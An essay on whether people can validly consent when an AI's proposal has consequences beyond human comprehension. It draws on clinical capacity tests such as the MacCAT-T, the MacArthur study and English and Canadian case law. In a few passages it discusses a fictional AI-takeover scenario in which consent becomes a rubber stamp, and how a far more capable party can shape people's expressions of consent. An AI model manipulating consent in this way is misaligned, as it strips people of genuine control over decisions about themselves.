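# Competence to consent when the consequences exceed human comprehension

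## What consent requires and why incomprehensible consequences are a problem

Consent is a person's permission for someone else to do something that would otherwise wrong them. For example, a surgeon needs a patient's permission to open her abdomen, because the same cut would otherwise be an assault. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on the ethics of social robots, quotes an older line that consent "transforms the brawl into the boxing match". A boxer who has agreed to fight has no complaint about punches that would wrong him in a brawl.

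The legal theorist Heidi Hurd compared consent to magic in *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), because a nod can make it permissible for someone else to do what was wrong a moment earlier. On Dempsey's account, an act done with valid consent no longer wrongs the person who gave it, but this leaves open whether it wrongs somebody else. In her later survey, *The Normative Force of Consent*, Hurd also says that consent alone may not make an action moral. If a patient agrees to an experimental implant that endangers her neighbours, for example, the neighbours still have a grievance. So "valid consent", meaning consent that succeeds in making an act permissible, settles only the consenting person's own claims.

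According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, one person also consents to another's doing something to them "under a certain description". For example, a man who lets a doctor touch him as part of a cancer examination has not permitted the doctor to touch him for some other purpose. A person who cannot understand the description will have trouble saying what they have permitted.

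### The conditions of informed consent

For a long time doctors did not think they needed a patient's consent, and in the Hippocratic tradition they were supposed to conceal most things from the patient. The doctrine of informed consent replaced this approach during the 20th century. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, called the voluntary consent of research subjects "absolutely essential". The modern doctrine usually sets five conditions for consent.

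The person must be competent, which means able enough to make the decision at hand. Clinicians and statutes often call this "decision-making capacity", and clinicians commonly test it as four separate abilities. The proposer must disclose what the act is, its risks and the alternatives, and the person must understand the disclosure. The choice must be voluntary, so it can't result from threats or deceit. The person must also actually authorize the act, whether by signing a form or by holding out an arm for the needle. Some philosophers, including Hurd, hold that consent is a state of mind rather than an outward sign, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that medicine seems to require at least some behaviour.

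Competence is specific to a decision, so nobody has to judge a person competent or incompetent in general. On the same afternoon, a man with mild dementia may be competent to accept a flu vaccination but not to enrol in a complicated drug trial. Many writers also hold that the ability he needs varies with the kind of intervention.

Competence is an ability, and understanding is what a person achieves by using it. A tired patient who skims the consent form is competent but has not understood it, and the remedy is to go through it with her again. A patient who could not understand the form however well anyone explained it is not competent to make that decision, so a proxy normally decides on her behalf.

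To count as competent to make a given decision, a person must be able to understand certain facts, called the relevant information. This does not mean understanding everything about an operation, which no patient can do, and a research volunteer does not need to know the history of the disease. Incomprehensible consequences are a problem mainly when they are part of the relevant information. If the person could never grasp such a consequence, a better explanation will not help, and their competence itself is in doubt.

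### Three ways of not understanding

People can fail to understand what will happen to them for quite different reasons, and the differences affect whether they can consent.

Sometimes nobody knows what the consequences of consenting will be. A volunteer in an early drug trial cannot learn what the drug will do to her liver in ten years, because the investigators don't know either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bioethicists consider ignorance of side effects compatible with informed consent when it results purely from the early stage of the science. That seems right, because the volunteer can understand the most important fact, that the long-term effects are unknown, and on that point she knows as much as the investigators do.

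More often the proposer knows the consequences and could explain them. This is the usual situation in a clinic, and misunderstandings are common even there. Patients misread statistics about risk, and participants in trials tend to assume that the trial exists for their own medical benefit, an error researchers call the therapeutic misconception. Plainer words and more time can at least help. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives a clearer example in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A chess program far stronger than any human sacrifices its queen, and it can explain the move by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. Few players would have found the sacrifice, but a player can check the twelve moves one at a time.

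Twelve moves is a short proof, however. Yampolskiy also points out that one could in principle rewrite any neural network as an enormous tree of "if" statements, which a human could read but not understand. An explanation can therefore be too long to understand even when each line is simple.

The remaining possibility is that the proposer knows the consequences but cannot explain them in human concepts. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, argues that a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field, would probably have options that no human could have thought of and that human concepts fit badly at best. He explains that he cannot give a direct example of such an option because any example a human author wrote down would be one that a human had thought of.

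So he reverses the situation and supposes that ants had somehow got humans to serve them according to the ants' own standards. Then a fungus starts to kill the colonies. In one version of the story, the humans may only give the ants information. They convey where the food and predators are, but they cannot explain infectious disease to an ant, and the ants die. In another version, the humans may act, but only in ways that ants could recognize. They steer infected ants away from the nest, but they may not use an antifungal because it is too far beyond anything an ant could understand, and many colonies collapse.

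Conitzer also tells a nastier version, in which the humans can do as they like and have a drive to kill anteaters. They set up anteater farms, release the animals beside the ant colonies and enjoy spearing them, usually in time to save the ants. The ants could not have anticipated this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards. The antifungal is a rescue and the farms are an atrocity, but both may be equally incomprehensible to the ants. This matters for consent because an ant that knew only that the humans intended something it could not comprehend would have no idea whether to want it.

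Conitzer writes about instructing a superintelligence, but his point also applies to consent, because a person who lacks the concepts to ask for something also lacks the concepts to evaluate an offer of it. There may be no human counterpart to the antifungal if AI does not have much further to go, a possibility Conitzer discusses but doubts. AI would then understand every subject about as well as a very gifted person could barely manage for one subject after a lifetime of study. People could still weigh in, with effort and help, and everything could be explained to them, if slowly. But this requires that nothing significant lies beyond what humans can learn. Conitzer cites quantum physics as a sign to the contrary, since after a century people have made little progress towards an intuitive grasp of it.

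Our lack of intuition for quantum mechanics is thin evidence that some consequences lie beyond all human concepts. Physicists calculate extremely well without that intuition, and patients don't need it to decide whether to have an MRI scan, even though the scan depends on quantum effects. Nobody has shown that such consequences exist. Conitzer's argument does establish the more modest point that our failure to think of an example is no evidence against them.

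The comprehension gap helps distinguish these situations. It is the difference between what the proposer knows about the consequences and what the person can grasp after the best available explanation. When nobody knows the consequences, there is no gap because both are equally ignorant. When the proposer could explain them, a good explanation closes or narrows the gap. When human concepts are inadequate, nothing anyone does can close it.

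The comprehension gap concerns consequences, which makes it different from the more familiar complaint that AI systems are black boxes. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) warns that institutions are beginning to delegate judgment to systems whose reasoning they cannot fully examine. That is a real problem, but a person can know quite well what a drug will do to her even if she has no idea why a system recommended it.

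### Maya's case

Maya, a hypothetical patient, is 50 and mentally well. She has a slow fatal disease and a 10% chance of living another five years. An AI far more capable than any human offers her one treatment, which is irreversible and would raise that chance to 90%. The AI tells her that some of its effects on how she will think cannot be described in human terms.

Maya meets most of the conditions of informed consent. She has no mental disorder, she can sign, and the AI has told her everything that words can convey, including the fact that some of the consequences can't be described. Although she is dying and has only one good option, her choice can still be voluntary, because the disease limited her options and the AI's offer added one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes about "no choice" situations, if having only one good option made consent invalid, no gravely ill patient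 could validly accept an unpleasant drug that was her only hope.

Understanding is the only requirement Maya does not fully meet. She understands the two percentages, and she knows that she cannot go back and that there will be effects she cannot understand. She does not know what those effects are, and no one can tell her. It is hard to see how that information could be irrelevant. If a surgeon warned her that an operation would leave her indifferent to her children, she would treat the warning as central to her decision. For all she can tell, the indescribable effects could be as grave as that, or they could be trivial or wonderful.

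A similar problem arises in ordinary life with what philosophers call transformative experiences, which change what a person knows or cares about so deeply that she cannot comprehend them in advance. Becoming a parent is the standard example. But prospective parents can talk to people who have been through it and can describe at least some of what happened, while Maya has nobody to ask who could put the missing part into words.

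*Can AI be Consentful?* (2025), which is about people letting AI developers use their data, identifies three assumptions behind traditional consent: that the permission is specific, that its results are foreseeable and that the person can reverse it. Someone who agrees to the use of a voice recording cannot foresee all the synthetic speech that a model may later produce from it. Maya's position would be worse on all three counts, since she could not say what she was permitting and could not take it back.

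### The dilemma for a consent rule

One appealing rule for powerful AI is that it may act on people only with their consent. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) gives a precise version, in which an autonomous system with superhuman abilities across the economy may not take actions affecting a person unless that person consents to the resulting effect in advance. The paper presents this rule as a social taboo in a fictional scenario and does not recommend it. *AI Has No Rights* (Hodel and Kotut, 2025) argues for something similar as an ideal. The operators of an AI system would have to state its purpose and risks and then obtain informed approval from everyone it affects, including people who never use it. The paper concedes that this is "practically infeasible".

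In a different line of work, *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* collects proposals for AI systems that would verifiably respect the natural boundaries of human beings. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* quotes one of the people behind these proposals, who writes as davidad, on a troubling limitation. A system under such a rule could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably could not keep them from dying of cancer, because cancer happens inside the boundary. Maya's disease does too. The natural solution is to make an exception for people who consent, as medicine does for surgery, but whether this works depends on what counts as consent.

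If consent requires understanding the consequences, the rule forbids nearly every action whose consequences humans can't comprehend. The AI may not treat Maya, and she will very probably die within five years. She is in the same position as Conitzer's ants with the antifungal, except that she knows the treatment exists. This is somewhat perverse, because asking for her consent was meant to leave the decision with her, and under the rule she can't make it.

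If a signature is enough for consent, Maya can have her treatment, but so can anyone an AI can get to sign, which may be everyone. Ramana Kumar's forum post *Consent across power differentials* explains why this problem does not depend on bad intentions. A babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and say it wants in different settings partly chooses the child's answer by choosing the setting. Similarly, a much more capable party can influence, even inadvertently, any sign it might use to check whether it is respecting someone's wishes. Kumar adds that respecting a person includes leaving her room to change her mind, but Maya's treatment is irreversible.

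In Critch and Tsimerman's story, the rule decays as companies run by AI employ people to carry out instructions that robots could have carried out, and the employees come to feel like a rubber stamp. Meanwhile, people entrust more and more decisions to the systems without scrutiny. The final disaster is caused by a narrower AI that the taboo never covered, so the story is not even fictional evidence that consent alone brings ruin. The rubber stamp is still a serious concern, because a signature protects nobody if an AI could obtain it for both the antifungal and the anteater farm.

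Consent could require more than a signature but less than full understanding. Some philosophers hold that it can be valid when a person knows that she understands the consequences poorly and chooses to go ahead anyway. Maya could meet that standard, but she could meet it just as easily if she would have hated the effects that the AI cannot describe.

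## How clinicians test the ability to decide

Doctors presume that an adult patient is competent and assess competence only when something makes them doubt it. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum describes a typical case in *Assessment of Patients’ Competence to Consent to Treatment* (2007). A 75-year-old woman with diabetes has a gangrenous ulcer on her left foot, and the surgeons recommend amputating the leg below the knee. She refuses because she feels she has lived long enough and does not want to lose a leg before she dies. Her internist of 15 years thinks she has become more confused over the past year and may now be depressed. Her refusal stands if she is competent, but otherwise someone else will decide whether to amputate.

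In principle, only a court can declare a patient incompetent. But Appelbaum points out that taking every doubtful case to a judge would probably bring both medicine and the courts to a halt, so in most cases a physician decides.

### The four abilities

Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso set out the usual test in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988). The test, which they took from standards American law already applied, has four parts: expressing a choice, understanding, appreciation and reasoning. The woman with the ulcer could pass or fail each part.

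To express a choice, she only has to indicate which option she wants, with or without words. She does this when she says no to the surgeons. She would fail if her illness made her accept the operation at breakfast, refuse it at noon and accept it again at dinner, because nobody could act on her answer.

Understanding means grasping the basic meaning of what the doctor has told the patient. The doctor checks by asking her to explain it in her own words, including the risks, the alternatives and what will happen without treatment. She passes if she explains that her foot is dying, that the surgeons want to remove the lower leg and that she will probably die if they don't. She fails if, after several careful explanations, she still thinks they are proposing a new dressing.

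Appreciation means recognizing that these facts apply to her and grasping what they would mean for her life. The woman might understand without appreciating if, for example, she explained very well what gangrene does to people but insisted that her own foot was merely dirty. Doctors often call this a lack of insight, and courts have recognized that patients who do not acknowledge their illness cannot make valid decisions about treating it. She passes if she accepts that the gangrene is in her foot and that it is likely to kill her.

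Reasoning means comparing the options and giving reasons for choosing one of them. A patient choosing between life in a wheelchair and dying soon passes if she says she has thought about both and prefers to die soon. The test concerns how she reaches her choice, even if her doctor considers it terrible, because patients have a right to make unreasonable choices. She would fail if she said she wanted above all to go on living, agreed that refusing treatment would kill her, and refused it anyway without being able to explain how these fit together.

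Appelbaum considers the woman competent to refuse if she can do all this, although he would want her to do it rather well because her life is at stake. Her depression and possible early dementia are reasons to assess her closely, but neither is enough to show that she is incompetent. About half of patients hospitalized with acute schizophrenia have no impairment in any of these abilities.

### An interview with the MacCAT-T

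A doctor can test the four abilities in an ordinary conversation or with a formal instrument. According to the review *Measures of healthcare decision-making ability in cognitive aging*, researchers have most often used the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T). This is a partly scripted interview of 15 to 20 minutes, usually about the patient's own illness. Grisso, Appelbaum and a colleague introduced it in *The MacCAT-T* (1997).

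Suppose an interviewer uses it with the woman who has gangrene. He tells her what is wrong with her foot, the benefits and risks of the operation the surgeons propose, and the alternatives, and he asks her to explain these things back to him. He then asks whether she believes that she has this condition and that the operation might help her. Next he asks how she is thinking about the decision. She can earn points for mentioning a consequence of one of the options, comparing the options, and thinking of a consequence he has not mentioned, such as no longer being able to climb the stairs to her bedroom. Finally, he asks what she wants to do.

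The clinician gives each answer two points if it is adequate, one if it is partly adequate and none if it is inadequate. The table shows the points available for each ability and how 76 people with Alzheimer's disease scored in *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*.

| Ability | Points available | Mean score in Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 6 | 3.5 |
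| Appreciation | 4 | 2.7 |
| Reasoning | 8 | 3.7 |
| Expressing a choice | 2 | 1.8 |

Most of these people could say clearly which treatment they wanted, but they scored an average of only 0.7 out of 2 points when asked to explain its benefits and risks. A clear choice is therefore poor evidence that a patient understands the treatment.

*Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* notes that the manual gives no pass mark and no total score, although some researchers have proposed cut-offs. A total would mislead. If the woman earned every point except the four for appreciation, she would have a high score of 16 out of 20, but she would be denying that she was ill, and that alone can make her decision invalid. Fixed cut-offs for the separate abilities would avoid this problem, but they wouldn't account for the fact that the amount of ability a patient needs depends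 on her illness, the treatment and what is likely to happen. So the interviewer has to combine the scores with everything else he knows about her and make a judgment.

An ambulance crew has no time for a lengthy assessment. In about 5% to 10% of emergency calls, the patient declines treatment or transport, and some of those patients may be dying. For such cases, *High-Risk Patient Refusals in the Prehospital Setting* (McNeilly, Maggiore and colleagues, 2025) recommends a checklist with one or two sample questions for each ability. The crew asks the patient what medical problem he is having, what could happen if he accepts or declines, why he doesn't want treatment, what matters most to him in deciding, and what he would like to do. The crew doesn't score the answers, but records whether the patient has capacity and calls a physician if in doubt.

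The checklist covers the same four abilities as the MacCAT-T but tests them more crudely, especially appreciation. When asked what could happen to him, a man with chest pain can repeat the crew's warning even if he doesn't believe it. Appelbaum suggests asking instead what the patient believes is wrong with his health, which is harder to answer by rote.

### What the MacArthur study found

Before Grisso and Appelbaum built the MacCAT-T, they used longer research instruments in *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III* (1995) to find out how many patients have trouble with each ability. They tested hospital patients with schizophrenia, major depression or ischemic heart disease (the angina group) in three American cities. They matched each patient with a healthy person from the community of the same sex and race and similar age and education.

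The researchers set the cut-offs for impaired understanding and reasoning so that fewer than 5% of any community group scored below them. They set a very cautious cut-off for appreciation, which people met only if they firmly denied that they were ill or that treatment could have any benefit. Healthy people did not take the appreciation test because they had no illness to acknowledge.

| Group | Understanding | Reasoning | Appreciation | At least one |
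|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia (75 people) | 28.0% | 24.0% | 22.6% | 52% |
| Depression (92) | 5.4% | 7.6% | 11.9% | 24% |
| Angina (82) | 7.3% | 0% | 2.4% | 12% |
| Community (249) | 2.4% | 2.0% | not tested | 4% |

Nearly half of the patients with schizophrenia performed adequately on every measure, which is strong evidence against treating a psychiatric diagnosis as proof of incompetence. Many people were impaired in one ability and adequate in the others, and a test of understanding alone would have missed them. The review *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* notes that half of the impaired patients with depression had trouble with appreciation.

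Among patients who failed to appreciate the value of treatment, those with schizophrenia most often believed it was meant to harm them, while those with depression most often believed they were too sick for anything to help. A depressed patient who believes this may still understand that the treatment works for other people.

People understood more when the information was explained in smaller parts. The researchers first read it all out at once, then went through it again one paragraph at a time, testing people after each paragraph. On the second round, the schizophrenia group's mean understanding score rose from 4.7 to 6.2 out of 10, and the healthy group's rose from 6.1 to 8.4. Repetition may explain some of the improvement, since everyone was hearing the information for the second time. Either way, a clinician should not conclude from one failed explanation that a patient cannot understand.

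The figures probably understate how common impairment is, because doctors kept some of the most disturbed patients out of the study. The study's definition of "impaired" is a more important limitation here. Grisso and Appelbaum chose their cut-offs because few healthy people score so low, and they warn that the cut-offs do not show how much ability a treatment decision requires. Such a standard is good at identifying people who need more help than others, but it could never show that everybody lacks an ability that a decision requires, because its benchmark is how healthy people perform.

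### How common incompetence is and whether assessors agree

A later meta-analysis by Sessums and colleagues covers a wider range of people. Fogal and Schwan (2023), in *Ditching decision-making capacity*, report that it found incapacity in 2.8% of healthy elderly adults, 20% of people with mild cognitive impairment, 26% of medical inpatients, 44% of nursing home residents and 68% of people with learning disabilities. Appelbaum cites one study of 302 acutely ill medical inpatients in which as many as 48% lacked capacity. Their doctors and nurses had noticed only about a quarter of these cases.

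They may have missed so many because people rarely question the competence of a patient who agrees with them. Grisso and Appelbaum cite research in which only about 7% of psychiatric inpatients refused treatment, a much smaller share than had impaired abilities in their own study, so most impaired patients go along with what the doctor proposes. This is a worry for anyone who wants to rely on consent to a superintelligence, because the people who said yes would attract the least scrutiny.

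Clinicians who do look into a patient's competence often disagree. In one study, five physicians watched videotaped assessments and judged whether each patient was competent. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was 0.14, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When researchers gave physicians specific legal standards similar to the four abilities, kappa rose to 0.46, a large improvement that still left plenty of disagreement.

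Agreement is much higher with the MacCAT-T. For the 1997 paper, three raters scored 20 patients and 20 healthy people. The university summary sheet *BioPsychoSocial Assessment Tools for the Elderly* gives the correlations between their ratings as 0.99 for understanding, 0.97 for expressing a choice, 0.91 for reasoning and 0.87 for appreciation. However, two raters could give a patient identical scores and still disagree about whether she was competent, because the instrument leaves that judgment to them. Appelbaum concedes that there is no clear standard against which to check clinical findings, and that different instruments identify different patients as impaired.

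### Whether the test should include values

The four abilities mostly concern facts and what a person does with them. In *The ability to value*, Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024) argue that this focus is too narrow. They describe a severely depressed patient who refuses life-saving treatment. He knows the treatment could save him and that he may die without it, and he can compare the two outcomes. But he doesn't care which happens, and he refuses only because refusing involves doing nothing. He might pass the usual test even though nothing matters to him and his decision therefore can't reflect what he values.

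Harcarik and colleagues would therefore add an ability to value. A person with this ability has values, can draw on them when making a decision, can apply them to the options and can act on the result. In anorexia, the last step may fail. Patients who refuse food often pass the MacCAT-T. One of them told researchers that, while in hospital, they badly wanted to eat the melon their mother had brought, but when the moment came, their hands shook and they could not eat it. On this account, the patient had decided to eat but could not carry out the decision.

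Doctors could call people incompetent just for having strange values. To prevent this, Harcarik and colleagues ask clinicians to assess how a patient uses values, not which values the patient holds. A man who wants surgeons to amputate a healthy leg because it feels alien to him may have an intact ability to value if he has weighed life without the leg against continuing distress. They also require any impairment to be substantial and to result from some dysfunction of the mind or brain.

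Appelbaum has resisted such additions. He thinks the four abilities can handle many of the supposed counterexamples, and he wants evidence that a new criterion would identify impaired people without also flagging unimpaired ones, and that assessors would apply it consistently. Harcarik and colleagues reply that appreciation can cover their cases only if clinicians stretch it to include the ability to value. They admit they have no data on how their criterion would perform and suggest collecting some. Their examples make a good case that something is missing from the four abilities. But MacCAT-T raters already agree least about appreciation, and a person's values are probably harder to observe than their beliefs about an illness, so Appelbaum's demand for evidence seems reasonable.

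### The case for abandoning the concept

Fogal and Schwan want to abandon the concept of decision-making capacity. They imagine two 40-year-olds, Hansel and Gretel, who both have moderate paranoia and mania and an infected toe. Their doctors recommend amputating the toe. Both refuse, partly because paranoia makes them distrust the doctors and partly because they don't want to lose a toe. Their choices are equally complicated, and they are equally good at understanding, appreciation and reasoning. But Hansel has other diseases, so another bout of sepsis would almost certainly kill him, whereas doctors could treat Gretel if she developed sepsis.

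Fogal and Schwan think that the doctors should overrule Hansel and accept Gretel's refusal. Standard practice can produce this result, because many clinicians require a greater ability to decide when more is at stake. They would find Hansel incompetent and Gretel competent.

Doctors defer to competent patients out of respect for autonomy, roughly a person's ability to govern her own life by her own beliefs and values. But Hansel's refusal is exactly as autonomous as Gretel's, and the two differ only in how dangerous they are. When the doctors call him incompetent, they overrule an autonomous choice for his own good while implying that it wasn't autonomous. Fogal and Schwan object to the doctors disguising what they are doing, but not to their overruling him.

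If clinicians hold everyone to the same standard whatever the danger, Hansel and Gretel are either both competent, and Hansel dies, or both incompetent, and Gretel loses a toe against her will. It doesn't help to say that Hansel's choice is somewhat autonomous but not autonomous enough to deserve respect. Gretel's choice is equally autonomous, so there would be no reason to respect hers either, and the amputation would be in her interest too.

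Fogal and Schwan want doctors to measure how autonomous a patient's decision is, rather than make a yes-or-no finding of capacity. Doctors would weigh the result openly against the patient's welfare, her values and fairness. Her decision would prevail if its autonomy were above some high level that most adults could reach. Critics may worry that this removes a safeguard for vulnerable patients. Fogal and Schwan answer that the present system already fails many of them, and that a doctor can write down the reasons for overruling a patient without mentioning capacity.

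This is a convincing argument against calling Hansel incompetent and leaving it at that. It is a weaker objection to Appelbaum, who acknowledges that the level of impairment that counts should reflect how society balances respecting patients against protecting them. A clinician who recorded how she struck that balance would already be doing much of what Fogal and Schwan ask. They also haven't yet built the measure they propose, and it would still have to assess understanding, appreciation and reasoning. Their scheme could give a patient partial credit for a partial grasp of her treatment, but someone would still have to assess how much she grasped.

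### Maya's interview

An interviewer gives the MacCAT-T to Maya, who is deciding whether to accept the AI's treatment. He tells her about her disease and her chances of survival with and without the treatment, and he explains that the treatment can't be undone. She repeats all of this accurately. She agrees that she is ill and that the treatment could help her. She compares her two chances of survival, adds that she might live to see her grandchildren, and says yes. She earns all 20 points, even though the interviewer has not mentioned the treatment's indescribable effects on her thinking.

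This omission would not show in the scores, because the interviewer marks Maya's answers against what he has told her. Appelbaum says examiners must first make sure that the patient has received the relevant information, and the AI has warned Maya about the effects. But including the warning would hardly change the result, since Maya would earn full marks again by repeating that the treatment will affect her thinking in ways nobody can describe. She could understand every word of the disclosure and still have very little idea of what may happen to her, unlike a patient who understands the disclosure for an ordinary operation.

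Maya can express a choice. If the effects themselves count as part of what she must understand, which is partly a legal question, she fails on understanding, because she can explain that the effects exist but not what they are. She does better on reasoning. People often make sensible decisions about unknown risks, and she can ask herself whether a much better chance of survival is worth an unknown change to her mind. But she can't compare that change with anything or work out its everyday consequences the way the woman with gangrene did when she thought of the stairs.

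Appreciation is the hardest ability for her to achieve because she could lack it even if she understood the treatment. Suppose the AI did find a description, such as a precise account of how the treatment would alter the way her memories influence her preferences. She might learn to paraphrase it correctly and recognize that it applied to her, yet still have no idea what it would be like to live that way, or whether she would still enjoy her children's company.

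The usual remedies wouldn't help Maya either. Clinicians restore lost abilities by treating a fever, reducing sedation, explaining again or bringing in someone the patient trusts. These measures address interference with the patient's thinking, and nothing is interfering with Maya's. The appreciation questions test for denial, and she isn't denying anything. Adding the ability to value as a criterion wouldn't detect the problem, because Harcarik and colleagues require a dysfunction of the mind or brain and Maya has none.

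The present test has never required patients to know what life after treatment would be like. The woman with gangrene has never lived with one leg, and nobody thinks this makes her incompetent. But she knows what walking is and what she uses her legs for, so she can work out a good deal of what losing one would mean. Maya has no similar knowledge from which to work out what the change to her mind would mean.

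## What the law says a person must understand

Whether Maya must understand the effects themselves, or only that there will be some, depends on what the law counts as relevant information. English and Canadian statutes both limit the relevant consequences to those that are "reasonably foreseeable", a test that is harder to apply when something other than a human foresees them.

### The tests in England and Ontario

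In England and Wales, section 3 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires that a person making a decision be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in deciding, and communicate her decision. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way and of not deciding at all. These abilities largely match the ones clinicians test, although the Act has no separate requirement of appreciation like the one in Northern Ireland's similar statute.

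Under the Act, a person understands enough if she can follow an explanation suited to her, such as one in simple language or with pictures, and she need only remember it briefly. Nobody may treat her as unable to decide until all practicable help has failed, or merely because her decision is unwise. Anyone who claims that she lacks capacity must also show that her inability to decide results from "an impairment of, or a disturbance in the functioning of, the mind or brain".

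Under Ontario's Health Care Consent Act, a patient is capable if she is able to understand the information relevant to the treatment and to appreciate the reasonably foreseeable consequences of accepting it, refusing it or making no decision.

The Supreme Court of Canada interpreted this test in *Starson v Swayze* (2003). Scott Starson, who had bipolar disorder and was exceptionally gifted in physics, refused medication because earlier drugs had dulled his thinking. A review board found him incapable, partly because it thought he denied being ill. The court upheld his right to refuse by six votes to three. The majority held that a patient does not have to call his condition an illness or agree with his doctor about its cause, but he must be able to recognize that its symptoms may be affecting him. The dissenting judges thought the board had enough evidence for its finding.

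The majority also stressed that the statute requires a patient to be able to appreciate the consequences, not to actually appreciate them. This protects patients whose doctors explained things badly, but it hardly helps Maya, because the AI has no better explanation to give.

### How a court decides what is relevant

Neither statute lists the facts a person must understand for each kind of decision. In *A Local Authority v JB*, a case about sex, Lord Stephens (2021) explained how a court should identify them. JB was a 38-year-old autistic man with brain damage from severe epilepsy, and he badly wanted a sexual partner. He understood how sex works, that a woman could become pregnant, and how to avoid disease. But he told a psychologist that a woman who had said yes could not change her mind partway through. If this made him incapable, he could not have any sexual relationships, because the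 Act does not let anyone else consent to sex on a person's behalf.

The court must first identify the decision the person faces. It then identifies the information relevant to that decision in the circumstances, including the foreseeable consequences for other people. Next it asks whether the person can understand and use this information, and finally whether any inability to do so results from an impairment.

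In JB's case, the outcome depended largely on the first step. The trial judge asked whether JB could consent to sex and concluded that he could, because he understood that he could give or withhold his own consent. The Court of Appeal asked whether he could decide to *engage in* sex, which made his partner's consent relevant too. The Supreme Court preferred the Court of Appeal's question because JB wanted to initiate sex, and it dismissed his appeal. It did not finally decide whether he had capacity, because the Court of Appeal had sent that question back to the trial judge.

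The resulting list of relevant information is short. JB would have to understand the nature and mechanics of sex, that the other person must be able to consent and must consent throughout, and that he himself may say yes or no. He would also have to understand that sex can make a woman pregnant and can transmit diseases, and that precautions such as condoms reduce the risk of disease. The list can be shorter when the decision concerns a particular partner. For example, pregnancy is irrelevant when both partners are men, and disease may be irrelevant to a faithful couple when one of them develops dementia.

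JB's lawyers objected that even this list would set people like him up to fail, because the criminal law of consent is complicated. They cited a guide for judges that listed eight ways of proving that consent was absent. Stephens replied that JB needed to understand only the basic point, because people of full capacity don't consider such details before having sex. More generally, a court may not require a person with an impairment to envisage more consequences, or analyse them in more detail, than people of full capacity do. According to a commentary on the legal website Mental Capacity Law and Policy, the issue is whether the information is something anyone should be able to understand. If it isn't, requiring a disabled person to understand it would be discriminatory.

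The wording of the decision could matter just as much for Maya. Her decision can accurately be described as whether to treat her disease or as whether to let an AI change how she thinks. The changes to her thinking look like side effects under the first description, but under the second they are the main thing she is deciding about, and a court could hardly leave them out of the relevant information.

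### Whose foresight counts

*JB* does not settle whose foresight makes a consequence reasonably foreseeable. This rarely matters when the proposer is human. A surgeon knows that thyroid surgery can damage the voice, and although few patients would guess this, they can understand it once she explains it. The law can therefore count what the surgeon foresees without requiring patients to understand anything beyond human ability. If an AI foresaw a consequence that it could not explain to any human, counting its foresight would require patients to understand something no human can. No court has decided such a case, so what follows extends the existing law rather than stating it.

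A court could apply a human standard, under which a consequence is part of the relevant information only if a human could grasp it after the best available explanation. Maya may pass easily, because she understands everything the AI can explain. *JB* offers some support for this standard. A court that followed Stephens would be reluctant to require Maya to envisage effects that people of full capacity could not envisage either.

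The less the AI can explain, the less Maya has to understand to be competent. Suppose it offers her two treatments with the same chance of success. The first has ten serious effects on her mind, including the loss of most of her memories of her children's early years, and the AI can describe them all. The second has ten equally serious effects, and the AI can't describe any of them. To be competent to accept the first treatment, Maya has to understand all ten effects. For the second, she only has to understand that there will be effects she can't understand. It would be strange if this made her more clearly competent to accept the treatment she knows less about.

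Stephens's reasoning also does not show that the human standard is demanding enough. His limit stops courts from asking more of disabled people than of everyone else. He did not argue that everyone else's level of understanding must be sufficient, and because the proposals came from humans, he had little reason to consider that it might not be.

The alternative is a proposer's standard, under which any consequence the proposer can reasonably foresee is relevant. Maya would then have to understand the effects themselves, which she can't do and perhaps nobody could. In England, she would still not lack capacity under the Act, because her inability does not result from an impairment, unless an ordinary human brain counts as one. In Ontario, she would be incapable, and someone else, such as a relative, would have to decide for her. But the substitute must also be capable with respect to the treatment,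 and the relative would fail for the same reason as Maya.

This standard also makes competence depend oddly on who offers the treatment. Suppose a human researcher had discovered the same treatment by chance and did not know what it would do to the mind. Maya could be competent to accept it from the researcher, as volunteers accept experimental drugs, but not from the AI. She would lose the right to choose because the AI knows much more about the treatment, even though the treatment would be no more dangerous.

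The human standard fits existing law better, mainly because the law asks what is reasonably foreseeable in order to identify what people can be expected to take into account. It would let Maya make the decision, at least if the AI had to disclose that the indescribable effects exist. But the test would leave out what made her competence doubtful, so it would still be unclear whether she understands enough for her consent to be valid.

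### When contentment counts as consent

On 2 June 2026, the UK Supreme Court accepted, only for a special purpose, a kind of consent that requires much less understanding than the Mental Capacity Act does. The case concerned adults who lack the capacity to choose their own care and aren't free to leave the places where they live. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids depriving people of their liberty without a proper legal procedure and entitles them to a speedy court review. Under the European Court of Human Rights' definition, a person is deprived of liberty only if she is confined, she has not validly consented to the confinement, and the state is responsible for it, so Article 5's safeguards don't apply if she has validly consented.

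The court had taken a strict view in *Cheshire West* (2014), a case about three people with serious disabilities who lived in community settings. The majority held that anyone under continuous supervision and control who was not free to leave was deprived of liberty, even if they were happy. Lady Hale wrote that "A gilded cage is still a cage". The case also came to stand for the rule that people who lack capacity to decide on their care can never validly consent to confinement. Referrals for authorization rose from 13,700 in the year before the ruling to 332,455 in England in 2023–24, when the backlog reached 123,790.

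Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to issue a code under which such people could consent by expressing positive wishes and feelings about their care. The region's Attorney General asked the Supreme Court whether this would be lawful. All seven judges held that it would be, and they overruled *Cheshire West*. Sales and Simler (2026), in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*, rejected the two-part test because a court must consider many other factors. They also rejected the assumption that someone without capacity cannot validly consent. Such a person can consent if she is aware enough of her living arrangements to know and communicate whether she is happy with them.

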